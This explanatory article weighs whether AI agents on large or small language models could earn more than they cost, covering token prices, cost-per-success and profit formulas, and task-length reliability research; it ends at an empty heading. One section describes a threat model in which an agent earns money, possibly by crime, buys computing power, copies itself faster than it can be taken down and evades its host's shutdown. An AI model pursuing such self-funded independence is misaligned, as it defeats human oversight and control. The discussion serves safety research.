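# Large or small: which AI model could earn more than it costs to run?

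## What it means for an AI agent to pay its own way

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. At each turn, the model reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, picks an action, and gets the result back as more text. The loop continues until the work is complete or someone stops it. Normally a person or a firm pays for the computing, but an agent pays its own way when it earns enough to cover its costs.

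A stronger model finishes more jobs but costs more per attempt. A cheaper model costs very little but fails more often, especially on long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it. It is not obvious which makes more money after costs. At November 2026 list prices, the stronger model can cost about sixty times as much to read and write the same amount of text, so the cheaper one can fail much more often and still make more, as long as each failure costs little.

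### What an agent spends

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text that can be shorter than a word. They quote prices per million tokens, with a higher rate for output (what the model writes) than for input (what it reads). The cost of a task depends on both these prices and how much the model has to read and write to finish it, as Exame pointed out in *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026).

Agents read much more than they write. In *더 강력하고 더 저렴해진 딥시크 V4.1 플래시*, OhmyNews describes a coding agent fixing a bug. The agent reads tens of thousands of tokens of code, searches for the relevant files, runs tools and reads the error messages, then may write a few dozen or a few hundred tokens. OhmyNews says agents commonly read hundreds of tokens for each one they write.

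The loop is what drives the reading up. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the agent has to send the entire record again at every step. If a job starts with B tokens of instructions and each step adds g tokens, then over n steps the model reads

n·B + g·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in all, and the second part grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Take an invented job that starts with 10,000 tokens and runs for 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens, 500 of them the model's own writing. The model writes 25,000 tokens and reads 2.95 million. With 100 steps the reading rises to 10.9 million, 3.7 times as much.

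Providers reduce this cost through caching. They store the part of the record that the model has already processed and charge a much lower rate when the agent sends it again. In the 50-step job, only 108,000 of the 2.95 million tokens are new to the model. The table below gives three models' prices in dollars per million tokens and what the job would cost on each. The main prices for Claude Fable 5.2, the top general model from the American company Anthropic, come from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), and its cached rate comes from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Exame gives the prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives those for V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

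| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | The 50-step job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $2.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $3.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.04 |

The last column is simple arithmetic and excludes Anthropic's separate fee for writing text to the cache. Without caching, the job would cost $24.60 on Fable 5.2, ten times as much. Fable 5.2 and Astra have the same headline prices, but the job costs nearly a quarter more on Astra, entirely because Astra's cached rate is higher. DeepSeek (2026) says that cache charges "often account for a large share of agent costs"; here they make up between a fifth and two fifths of the bill. DeepSeek's rates double at peak hours, which raises the cost of the job to eight cents.

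The number of tokens a model writes also affects its cost. Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, and developers cannot turn this off, according to TecAdmin. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens at each step instead of 500, and the extra tokens were reasoning that the agent then discarded, output alone would cost $4, more than the total cost in the table.

All this assumes that the agent buys its model by the token, through a provider's interface (an API). It could instead rent hardware and run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, but it would then pay by the hour whether or not it had work. Yotta Labs (2026), which itself sells access to models, says that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in practice needs a machine with at least eight graphics processors. If such a machine rents for $20 an hour, renting is cheaper than paying four cents a job by the token only above about 500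 jobs an hour. A single agent doing one job at a time would complete far fewer.

### Frontier, open-weight, cheap and small

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. Fable 5.2 and Astra are both closed frontier models, which means outsiders can use them through an interface but cannot download them. "Large" usually means a frontier model, and "small" tends to mean everything else, which groups together several different kinds of model.

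DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is cheap and open-weight, with a licence that permits commercial use, but it is not small. It has 552 billion parameters and uses 16 billion at a time when it writes. Small models in the stricter sense, like those in PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House*, fit on a laptop or a single chip. Because Flash's weights are public, other companies can sell access too. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a page of software documentation, lists nine sellers, whose peak prices run from $0.135 to $0.30 for input and from $0.42 to $1.20 for output. Closed models can also be cheap. According to Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, OpenAI charges $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on its closed GPT-6 Luna, less than DeepSeek charges.

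The buyer of a cheaper model gives up some ability. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, gives DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash 45 points on its intelligence index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, the highest scorer when Tom's Hardware reported the figures in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. Fable 5.2 came out later and is stronger than Opus 5.5 by Anthropic's own tests. The gap in reliability may matter more to an agent that sells its work. On the firm's test of factual knowledge, the DeepSeek model answered 43% of the questions correctly, a good result for an open-weight model, but it ranked among the lowest overall because it tends to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A confident wrong answer is worse for a seller than no answer, since the customer may find the error only after paying.

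### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put the requirement in one line. Over some period, such as a day or a week, an agent funds itself if

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference is the cost of running the model, calculated above, whether the agent pays by the token or rents processors. Tools are outside services the agent calls, such as web search, which DeepSeek prices at $0.75 per 1,000 queries, according to Tom's Hardware. Cloud covers the server and storage on which the agent's program runs. Transactions are the fees for moving money, which Qu and colleagues treat as cryptocurrency fees. Retries are the computing and tool calls wasted when an attempt fails.

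The choice of model directly sets the inference bill. It also affects the cost of retries, because a weaker model fails more often and each failure costs more with an expensive one. Tool costs vary somewhat, since a model that searches inefficiently makes more calls. Server and transaction fees hardly change, so they make up a larger share of a cheap model's costs. If fees come to ten cents a job, an agent that spends four cents on inference gains little from a further cut in token prices, while for one that spends $2.43, the fees add little to the total.

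Revenue depends on the model too. Customers pay for work they accept, so a model that delivers acceptable work more often earns more from the same number of attempts. Comparing costs alone therefore makes the cheaper model look better than it is.

The sum leaves out the later cost of a bad delivery, in refunds or lost customers, and any marketplace commission, which has to come off revenue first. Anyone using it must also avoid counting a failed attempt under both inference and retries. Because the sum describes an average, an agent with a positive expected surplus can still run out of money in a bad week, so Qu and colleagues have the agent keep a reserve.

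Two figures in the paper give a sense of scale. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $168 for a week of continuous use. A developer's post on LinkedIn describes an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If that agent had cost as much to run as M2.5, it would have had about $32 left that week for tools, servers, fees and failures. But the figures describe different systems, and both come from people with something to promote.

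Qu and colleagues use the condition to mark the second of four levels of independence. At level 1, a human sponsor pays the agent's costs. At level 2, the agent controls its own funds and covers its own costs, although its host can still switch it off. At level 3, it can also start new copies faster than anyone takes them down, and at level 4, it can also revise its own strategies and code as circumstances change.

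### Why AI safety researchers ask

The question comes from research on AI systems that might operate outside anyone's control. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) asked whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. They worked at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and was then called ARC Evals. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) restates METR's scenario, in which an agent makes money by honest work or by crime, spends it on computing power, and installs itself on the new machines.

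Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents and set them 12 tasks related to this chain. The agents completed only the easiest. The researchers were not much reassured, because they could not rule out that the next generation of models would do better. Several generations have followed, so the scores are now of historical interest, though the chain remains more relevant.

Money matters in METR's chain because an agent that cannot cover its costs stops when its sponsor stops paying, however good it is at copying itself. This limit is real but not absolute, since the chain also allows for an agent that obtains computing power with resources other than money. Breaking even does not by itself make an agent dangerous. A bookkeeping agent could be a good product that covers its own costs, and its owner could still close its account.

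The number of parties that hold a viable model depends on which models can break even. If only frontier models can, a few companies hold them all, and each can refuse to serve an agent it finds suspicious. If a model like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can, anyone with access to an eight-processor machine can run one, and DeepSeek cannot recall the copies already released. If a laptop model can, the number of holders has no practical limit. Which models break even may change from year to year, as prices fall and open-weight models catch up with older closed ones.

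Cost is currently an obstacle to the more worrying cases. An agent that rents its own hardware is beyond the model provider's control, but with V4.1 Flash it pays far more per job than one that buys tokens, unless it has hundreds of jobs an hour. Qu and colleagues still see a risk despite obstacles of this kind. They think control by providers and governments affects how common self-funding agents become, but even a few agents that are hard to shut down could do disproportionate harm.

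### Doing the work, doing it cheaply enough, and getting hired

People often confuse three questions when they ask whether an agent can pay its own way. Can the model do the work? Can it do the work for less than it is paid? Can it find anyone who will pay?

Suppose the 50-step job is tidying a small firm's customer list, and Fable 5.2 does it well every time. If the firm pays $2 for the job, the agent still loses money, because each attempt costs $2.43. On DeepSeek's model, at four cents an attempt, the agent could fail nine times out of ten and spend only 40 cents on computing for each good list, provided it could identify the good list before sending anything to the firm. Neither model would earn anything if the firm refused to give its customer list to unknown software.

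Test scores help answer only the first of these questions. Answering the second requires knowing what each attempt cost and what the finished work would sell for, but Qu and colleagues say that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and operating cost together. Answering the third requires real customers. Even a capable agent faces obstacles here, because it has no legal identity, which makes ordinary banking difficult, and because platforms suspend accounts and change their rules.

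Qu and colleagues expect agents to push down pay for standardised digital tasks, which would also reduce what the agents themselves earn. Once many agents can produce a good customer list for 40 cents, few firms will keep paying $2 for one. An agent's margin today is therefore a poor guide to its margin once it has more competitors.

Qu and colleagues answer the objection that self-funding is too difficult by arguing that an agent need not make a profit at everything. Profiting from one narrow kind of job, some of the time, would be enough. That is right, but it makes the claim much narrower. Such an agent depends on that kind of job continuing to pay, and Qu and colleagues themselves expect profit opportunities to decay.

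## Profit per job, per hour and per dollar

A model that fails nine times in ten can still produce a good customer list for 40 cents, if the agent can tell which list is good. This cost per success is the simplest way to compare a cheap, unreliable model with an expensive, reliable one. But an agent that always picked the model with the lowest cost per success would sometimes earn much less than it could.

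### Cost per success

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a job produces acceptable work, and c what the agent spends on an attempt, whether it succeeds or fails. Suppose the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, and needs N attempts on average. It always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p, and the average spending for one acceptable result is

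cost per success = c / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposed cost per success as a general measure for language models. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost per success, however low its price.

In an invented example, a cheaper model succeeds 40% of the time, and each attempt costs $0.10 and takes 10 minutes. A stronger model succeeds 80% of the time, and each attempt costs $2 and takes 20 minutes. The cheaper model costs $0.25 per success and the stronger one $2.50, because the stronger model costs 20 times as much per attempt but succeeds only twice as often.

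With real models, the ranking depends on the problem. Erol and colleagues tested ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025 on six sets of questions, running each model eight times on every question. They sorted the models into lightweight ones (under $1 per million tokens), large general ones, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also estimated a human expert's fee for each question, and used that fee wherever the model would have cost more or never got the answer right. The table gives the best result in each class, in dollars per correct answer.

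| Questions | Lightweight | Large | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 0.00005 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Questions that test for social bias | 0.0074 | 0.0062 | 0.011 |
| Graduate-level science | 18.58 | 10.43 | 8.07 |
| Competition maths | 1.31 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Harder competition maths (AIME) | 10.67 | 8.67 | 2.03 |

Erol and colleagues conclude that lightweight models are most cost-effective for basic quantitative tasks, large models for questions that need knowledge, and reasoning models for hard maths. Their figures support this for plain addition and competition problems, but less so for knowledge, since a reasoning model had the lowest cost on the science questions. The results date from 2025, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested. The cost of a correct answer on the easier competition problems was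 already halving about every 2.6 months.

An AIME problem costs $20 if the human expert has to solve it, while the models cost cents or less, so nearly all of the $10.67 in the last row is the expert's fee for problems that the model never solved. Reasoning models came out ahead because every problem had to be solved, by the expert if the model failed. The ranking changes if unsolved problems can be skipped. Llama 3.1 8B, the cheapest model in the test, got 12.5% of the AIME answers right at about 0.02 cents per attempt, or less than 0.2 cents per correct answer. OpenAI's o3-mini got 77% right at about two cents per attempt, or 2.6 cents per correct answer. Llama was therefore more than ten times cheaper per correct answer, even on the hardest maths in the study.

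Erol and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they replaced American fees with Indian ones. The expert became cheaper, so each failure cost less, and the results shifted slightly towards lightweight models. They also ran 16 customer-service tasks, which are closer to a working agent's job. The best model of each class cost nearly the same on these tasks, between $1.22 and $1.30 each with the human as fallback, compared with $2.06 for the human alone.

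Cost per success has a serious weakness, because it assumes that someone can recognise a success for free. The same researchers demonstrate this by having Llama 3.1 8B answer the science questions at random. Guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and the cost per correct answer came out at $0.0002, far below that of every real competitor. The guesses are useless, because nobody can tell which quarter of them to keep.

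Zellinger and Thomson (2025) argue in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* that the derivation uses the wrong number of attempts, 1/p, because repeated attempts at one fixed question do not reliably produce a right answer. The objection is weaker against Erol and colleagues, who define p separately for each problem and assign an infinite cost to any problem the model cannot solve, but it is a good objection to the shortcut of dividing average cost by average success rate. Suppose the cheaper model's 40% success rate is an average of 80% on half of the jobs and zero on the other half. The shortcut still gives a cost per success of 25 cents, but the model could retry half of the jobs forever without succeeding.

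### From cost to profit

Cost per success also doesn't measure how many successes the agent gets. Suppose each job pays $20, and the customer either accepts the first delivery or goes elsewhere. The cheaper model costs almost nothing to run, but it goes unpaid on six jobs in ten.

If V is the payment for an accepted job, an attempt brings in pV on average, and the profit per attempt is

pV − c

The cheaper model makes an average profit of 0.4 × $20 − $0.10 = $7.90 per job, and the stronger model makes 0.8 × $20 − $2 = $14.00. The stronger model therefore makes 77% more per job, even though its cost per success is ten times as high.

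Attempts also take time. If one attempt takes t hours, and the agent always has another job waiting, its profit per hour is

(pV − c) / t − f − s

where f is its fixed costs per hour, such as a server, and s is what it spends per hour on finding work. Fixed costs that are the same for both models cannot change which one earns more, though they can make both unprofitable.

In *The Economic Implications of Large Language Model Selection*, Xexéo, Braida and colleagues (2024) worked out an early version of the profit per attempt that also subtracts the harm a failure does. They point out that p combines the probability that the model does its task correctly with the probability that the correct work then has the desired effect on the business. For an agent selling its work, the second is the probability that the customer accepts and pays. A benchmark score measures at best the first, so using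 it as p will usually overstate the agent's chance of being paid.

When is the stronger model worth its price on a single attempt? Write p₁ and c₁ for the cheaper model and p₂ and c₂ for the stronger one. The stronger model earns more if p₂V − c₂ > p₁V − c₁, which rearranges to

V > (c₂ − c₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

The right-hand side is the extra cost divided by the extra chance of being paid, which in the example is $1.90 / 0.4 = $4.75. At a payment of exactly $4.75, both models earn $1.80 per attempt. Below that, the cheaper model earns more, even when each job allows only one attempt. At $1, the cheaper model makes 30 cents per attempt and the stronger one loses $1.20. The stronger model would lose money at that payment even if it always succeeded, because each attempt costs $2.

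The difference in success rates matters as much as the difference in price. In the 50-step job priced earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $2.39 more per attempt than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If Fable succeeded 40 percentage points more often, it would be more profitable for any payment above about $6. If it succeeded only 10 points more often, the payment would have to exceed $23.90.

Zellinger and Thomson reach the same rule from the buyer's side. They charge each model for its computing, its delay and each wrong answer. For an agent that loses its payment when it fails, the price of an error is V. They compared three reasoning models with three non-reasoning models on 500 hard maths questions. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question but made far fewer mistakes. Ignoring delay, they had the lower total cost once an error cost more than one cent, according to the paper's introduction,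 or 20 cents, according to its results. The discrepancy hardly matters because both amounts are small. Twenty cents pays for about five minutes' work by a person earning a little over $2 an hour.

They conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually take the most powerful model available. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), which simulates companies' security teams, reaches a similar conclusion: accuracy decides whether automation can pay off, and the model's price is secondary. Xexéo and colleagues illustrate why with a task that gains $10 if it succeeds and loses $1 if it fails. Cutting the prompt to a twentieth of its length saves less than half a cent, while losing one percentage point of success costs 11 cents.

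This is good advice for a hospital or a security team. Its choice of model doesn't affect which patients or alerts arrive, it must deal with each one, and a failure wastes something it cannot replace. The advice can be wrong for an agent that can drop a failed job and pick up another.

### Jobs, time and money

Which of the two invented models earns more depends on whether the agent is short of jobs, time or money. The figures below assume a payment of $20 and leave out fixed costs and the cost of finding work.

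| | Cheaper model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per job, one attempt allowed | $7.90 | $14.00 |
| Profit per job, free retries on the same job | $19.75 | $17.50 |
| Profit per hour, unlimited jobs | $47.40 | $42.00 |
| Profit per dollar spent, one attempt per job | $79 | $7 |

If jobs are scarce and each allows one attempt, the stronger model earns more, because each failure uses up a job worth $20. If the agent can instead retry until it succeeds, at no cost beyond the attempts themselves, it always collects the $20 and spends c/p per job on average. The cheaper model then earns $2.25 more per job, because its cost per success is lower by that amount.

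The result in that row depends heavily on the "free" assumption. If the number of attempts is limited, the cheaper model earns more only when the limit is at least five and retrying helps. If it can do only half of the jobs, as in the example above, and gives up after five attempts, it earns about $9.70 per job, which is less than the stronger model would earn with a single attempt.

When jobs are unlimited, time is the main constraint. The cheaper model makes six attempts an hour at an average profit of $7.90 each, and the stronger one makes three at $14.00. Both complete an average of 2.4 jobs an hour, so they bring in the same revenue, but the cheaper model makes $5.40 more profit an hour because it costs less to run. This difference is the same at any payment per job, but only because the example makes the cheaper model exactly twice as fast. If it took 12 minutes per attempt instead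 of 10, it would earn $39.50 an hour, less than the stronger model's $42.00. When pay is high, the number of successes per hour matters more than the cost of computing.

A stronger model can earn more per job but less per hour because it takes longer. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by adding the value of a model's time to the price of its tokens. An agent running the cheaper model earns 79 cents a minute. Switching to the stronger model gains it $6.10 on a job but takes 10 more minutes, in which the cheaper model would have earned another $7.90. Delay had a similar effect in Zellinger and Thomson's test. When they priced a minute at $10, the error cost at which reasoning models came out ahead rose to $10 according to their introduction, but $100 according to their results.

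The cheaper model's hourly advantage is fragile because it needs twice as many jobs. If the agent spends three minutes finding each job, the cheaper model earns $36.46 an hour and the stronger one $36.52. The stronger model also earns more per hour if the agent instead pays a fee of more than $1.80 to find each job. Even when jobs are plentiful, finding them can take enough time or money that an agent should not waste them.

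It is also unclear whether an agent is ever short of time. Unlike a person, an agent that buys its model by the token can run ten copies at once, and ten copies of the cheaper model earn $474 an hour. If jobs were unlimited, it could keep adding copies until it reached the provider's usage limits or ran out of money. Time is more likely to limit an agent that rents a machine, because the machine can do only so much in an hour and the rent is the same however much it does.

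When money is short, profit per dollar spent matters most. An agent with $2 left can make one attempt with the stronger model, for an expected profit of $14, or 20 attempts at different jobs with the cheaper one, which bring in $160 on average. In an example from Xexéo and colleagues, the more expensive model also earned more per transaction ($9.44 against $7.80) but returned less per dollar spent ($944 against $15,599). These returns are so high because each transaction cost a cent or less, and a business that can easily find the extra cent should choose the higher earnings. Even the agent with $2 isn't short of money for long, because one $20 payment covers 10 attempts with the stronger model. The shortage lasts longer when pay is close to cost or customers pay late, and the agent may then run out of money before it earns the average profit.

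When work is plentiful, the agent can also choose its jobs. If the cheaper model could recognise the half of the jobs that it completes 80% of the time, and take only those, it would earn $95.40 an hour instead of $47.40. Current evidence on whether models can do this is not encouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each of which paid $1 for success and deducted $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

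Every model overestimated its chances. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures, cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and made more money. It did this mostly by becoming more cautious, and hardly improved at telling which contracts it could do. These are older models, but Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger ones were not generally better at this, except within the Claude family. An agent that sets p too high will take jobs that lose money, and may also pick the wrong model for profitable jobs.

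The one-attempt case best fits commissioned work, such as a report, design or repair, where the customer judges the first result. Free retries suit work that a program can check before anyone else sees it, such as converting files to a fixed format or writing code for which the customer has supplied good tests. The hourly case fits large pools of small, standard tasks, such as labelling data, and work that the agent sells without a particular customer in mind, such as the blog posts in Qu and colleagues' example.

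Plentiful jobs usually pay badly because many others can do them, and well-paid jobs are usually hard to get. If so, the payment threshold and the supply of jobs tend to favour the same model. A labelling task that pays 50 cents is below the threshold, and the next one is easy to find. A $500 commission is far above it, and an agent that fails may wait a long time for another. The choice is harder for work that pays perhaps $5 to $50, where a few minutes of searching or a few percentage points in the success rate can change which model earns more.

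## How success falls as tasks get longer

A real model's success rate depends on the job, especially its length, unlike the fixed rates of 40% and 80% given to the two invented models. An agent that almost always gets a two-step job right may almost never finish a hundred-step one, and an agent that runs on a cheaper model usually starts failing that often on shorter jobs.

### When every step has to be right

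Suppose a job takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability r, and a single mistake ruins the job. If a mistake is equally likely at every step, whatever happened before, the success rate is

p = rⁿ

The probability r is the agent's reliability on each step. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) gives the example of two models with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.99. Over 20 steps, the first succeeds about 36% of the time and the second about 82%, so a gap of four percentage points on one step grows to 46 points over the whole job.

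The two invented models could be even closer than this on a single step. If their job took 50 steps, success rates of 40% and 80% would mean that they get each step right 98.2% and 99.6% of the time. At the same per-step rates, they would complete a 100-step job 16% and 64% of the time, making the stronger model four times as likely to succeed, up from twice as likely at 50 steps.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of steps at which the success rate drops to a chosen level s:

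n = ln s / ln r

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing a task falls to 50% after 69 steps. At 99.9%, it falls to 50% after 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this calculation to argue that short tests can hide progress, because a gain of less than one percentage point on a single step can make the longest feasible job ten times longer.

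The formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake and is as reliable at the end of a job as at the start. Neither assumption holds for real agents, so the formula is best used as a baseline.

### Time horizons and half-lives

Steps are a poor measure of length for real work, because two agents can take very different numbers of steps to do the same job. METR instead measures a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. At that rate, an agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the agent may need only minutes.

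METR uses tasks from software engineering, cybersecurity and related fields, and determines how long each takes a human. It runs every model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. Suppose the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human work that a task contains. A task twice as long is then like two tasks in a row, both of which must succeed. Let h be the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It succeeds on a quarter of tasks of length 2h and an eighth of tasks of length 3h. A task of length t contains t/h such periods, so

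p = 2^(−t/h)

This is the compounding formula with human working time in place of steps. Ord calls h the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. He drew the curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted roughly as well as METR's own curve, even though it has one adjustable number instead of two. He did not test the fit formally.

The half-life model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed more often. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is about a quarter. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than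 50% horizons across models. A seller whose customers accept only one attempt may need a higher success rate, and would then have to sell tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revised figures, estimates that they have doubled about every 3.5 months for recent models, or grown about tenfold a year. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also warned in the original paper that it had too little data to measure the horizon for a 95% success rate with confidence.

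These horizons were also measured on unusually tidy tasks. Ord points out that a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and resource limits are loose. Paying customers are likely to set vaguer tasks, so an agent's horizon on paid work may be shorter.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The half-life model predicts that 80% horizons are about a third as long as 50% horizons, but METR found a larger gap. This suggests that real success rates fall more gradually than the model predicts, with rates below the half-life curve on short tasks and above it on long ones.

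In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for this kind of reason. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when things fail. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. The failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on if k is below 1, and to rise if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, with many near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table compares the two curves for an AI model with a one-hour horizon.

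| Human time for the task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Weibull (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% |

The choice of curve matters greatly for a cheaper model. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a model that is a year behind the best one has about a tenth of the best model's horizon. On a task that the best model completes half the time, the trailing model would succeed once in a thousand attempts under the constant rate, but about once in 16 under the Weibull curve. If attempts are cheap and recognising a success costs nothing, succeeding once in 16 attempts could be profitable.

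There isn't enough data to tell which curve is right at the extremes. Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. He concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

k also may not measure how the failure rate changes within a task, because an agent can find some tasks harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of its tasks and 20 minutes on the rest. It completes 48% of one-hour tasks. A single half-life would then imply 23% at two hours, but the agent completes 36% because it still does well on the easier half. The failure rate appears to fall over time, although it is constant on each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves alone cannot rule it out.

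Zhao's solution is to look at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example, the agent succeeds twice on 36% of one-hour tasks, the same as its success rate for a single two-hour run. If double successes are more common than single successes on tasks twice as long, the failure rate rises during a task.

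Zhao applied the test to METR's public records and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in the older of two data releases, the rate appeared to rise. In the newer release, that result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a rising rate could mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and that he checked it. The paper gives good reason not to draw strong conclusions from k, but it is weaker evidence that agents get worse during a task.

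If the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, rather than each having a failure rate that falls as the agent works, a seller's cheap model can do well on long jobs of the kinds it is good at. But retrying a failed job helps less. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, when about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. An agent that has failed a job once is therefore more likely to fail it again than its average failure rate suggests.

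### How mistakes spread and how agents repair them

Experiments that score every step can show more directly whether agents become less reliable during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They scored each addition separately, so an earlier wrong total did not make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy still declined as the turns went by.

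The decline could come from the growing length of the record or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when the record was fully correct, and it fell further as they added errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long correct record almost perfectly but still did worse when it contained mistakes. The researchers call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a record full of errors with more errors.

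Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. The problem may be smaller for today's reasoning models, though the experiment used simple sums and 2025 models. Reasoning also raises the running cost, so a cheaper model that needs more of it to stay reliable loses part of its price advantage.

Dropping old text from the record could be a cheaper fix, because the agent would have less to read at every step, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models on four kinds of artificial task, 10,664 runs in all, and found that success fell more steeply with the number of steps when the agent saw only recent turns and a carried-over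 summary of the state instead of the full record. The two results are compatible if the discarded text sometimes contains mistakes and sometimes contains information that the agent still needs.

In Mittal's long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Agents rarely recovered after a first mistake, so part of this fall may come from later steps building on earlier wrong results. Still, in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve that assumes a constant failure rate described success better than the two alternatives Mittal tried. Such a simple curve can fit final outcomes reasonably well even when reliability changes during a run.

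Agents that repair their mistakes do better than compounding predicts. If an agent notices and fixes a share d of its mistakes before they do harm, its effective per-step reliability is

1 − (1 − r)(1 − d)

A model that gets 95% of steps right and fixes four out of five of its mistakes is as reliable as one that gets 99% of steps right and fixes none. Over 20 steps, fixing those mistakes raises the first model's success rate from 36% to 82%.

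There is less evidence on how often agents manage this in real work. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and 32 by a newer one. The older model tended to repeat actions that had already failed, while the newer one was much better at adapting after a mistake. Agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback. A coding agent gets an error when its program crashes, but an agent that misreads a customer's request may get no sign of the mistake until the customer complains.

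In METR's data, people's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their failure rate were constant, that share would halve with every further 1.5 hours, reaching about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people correct earlier failures more often than agents do. He also noted that the data mix people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

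### How far smaller models fall behind

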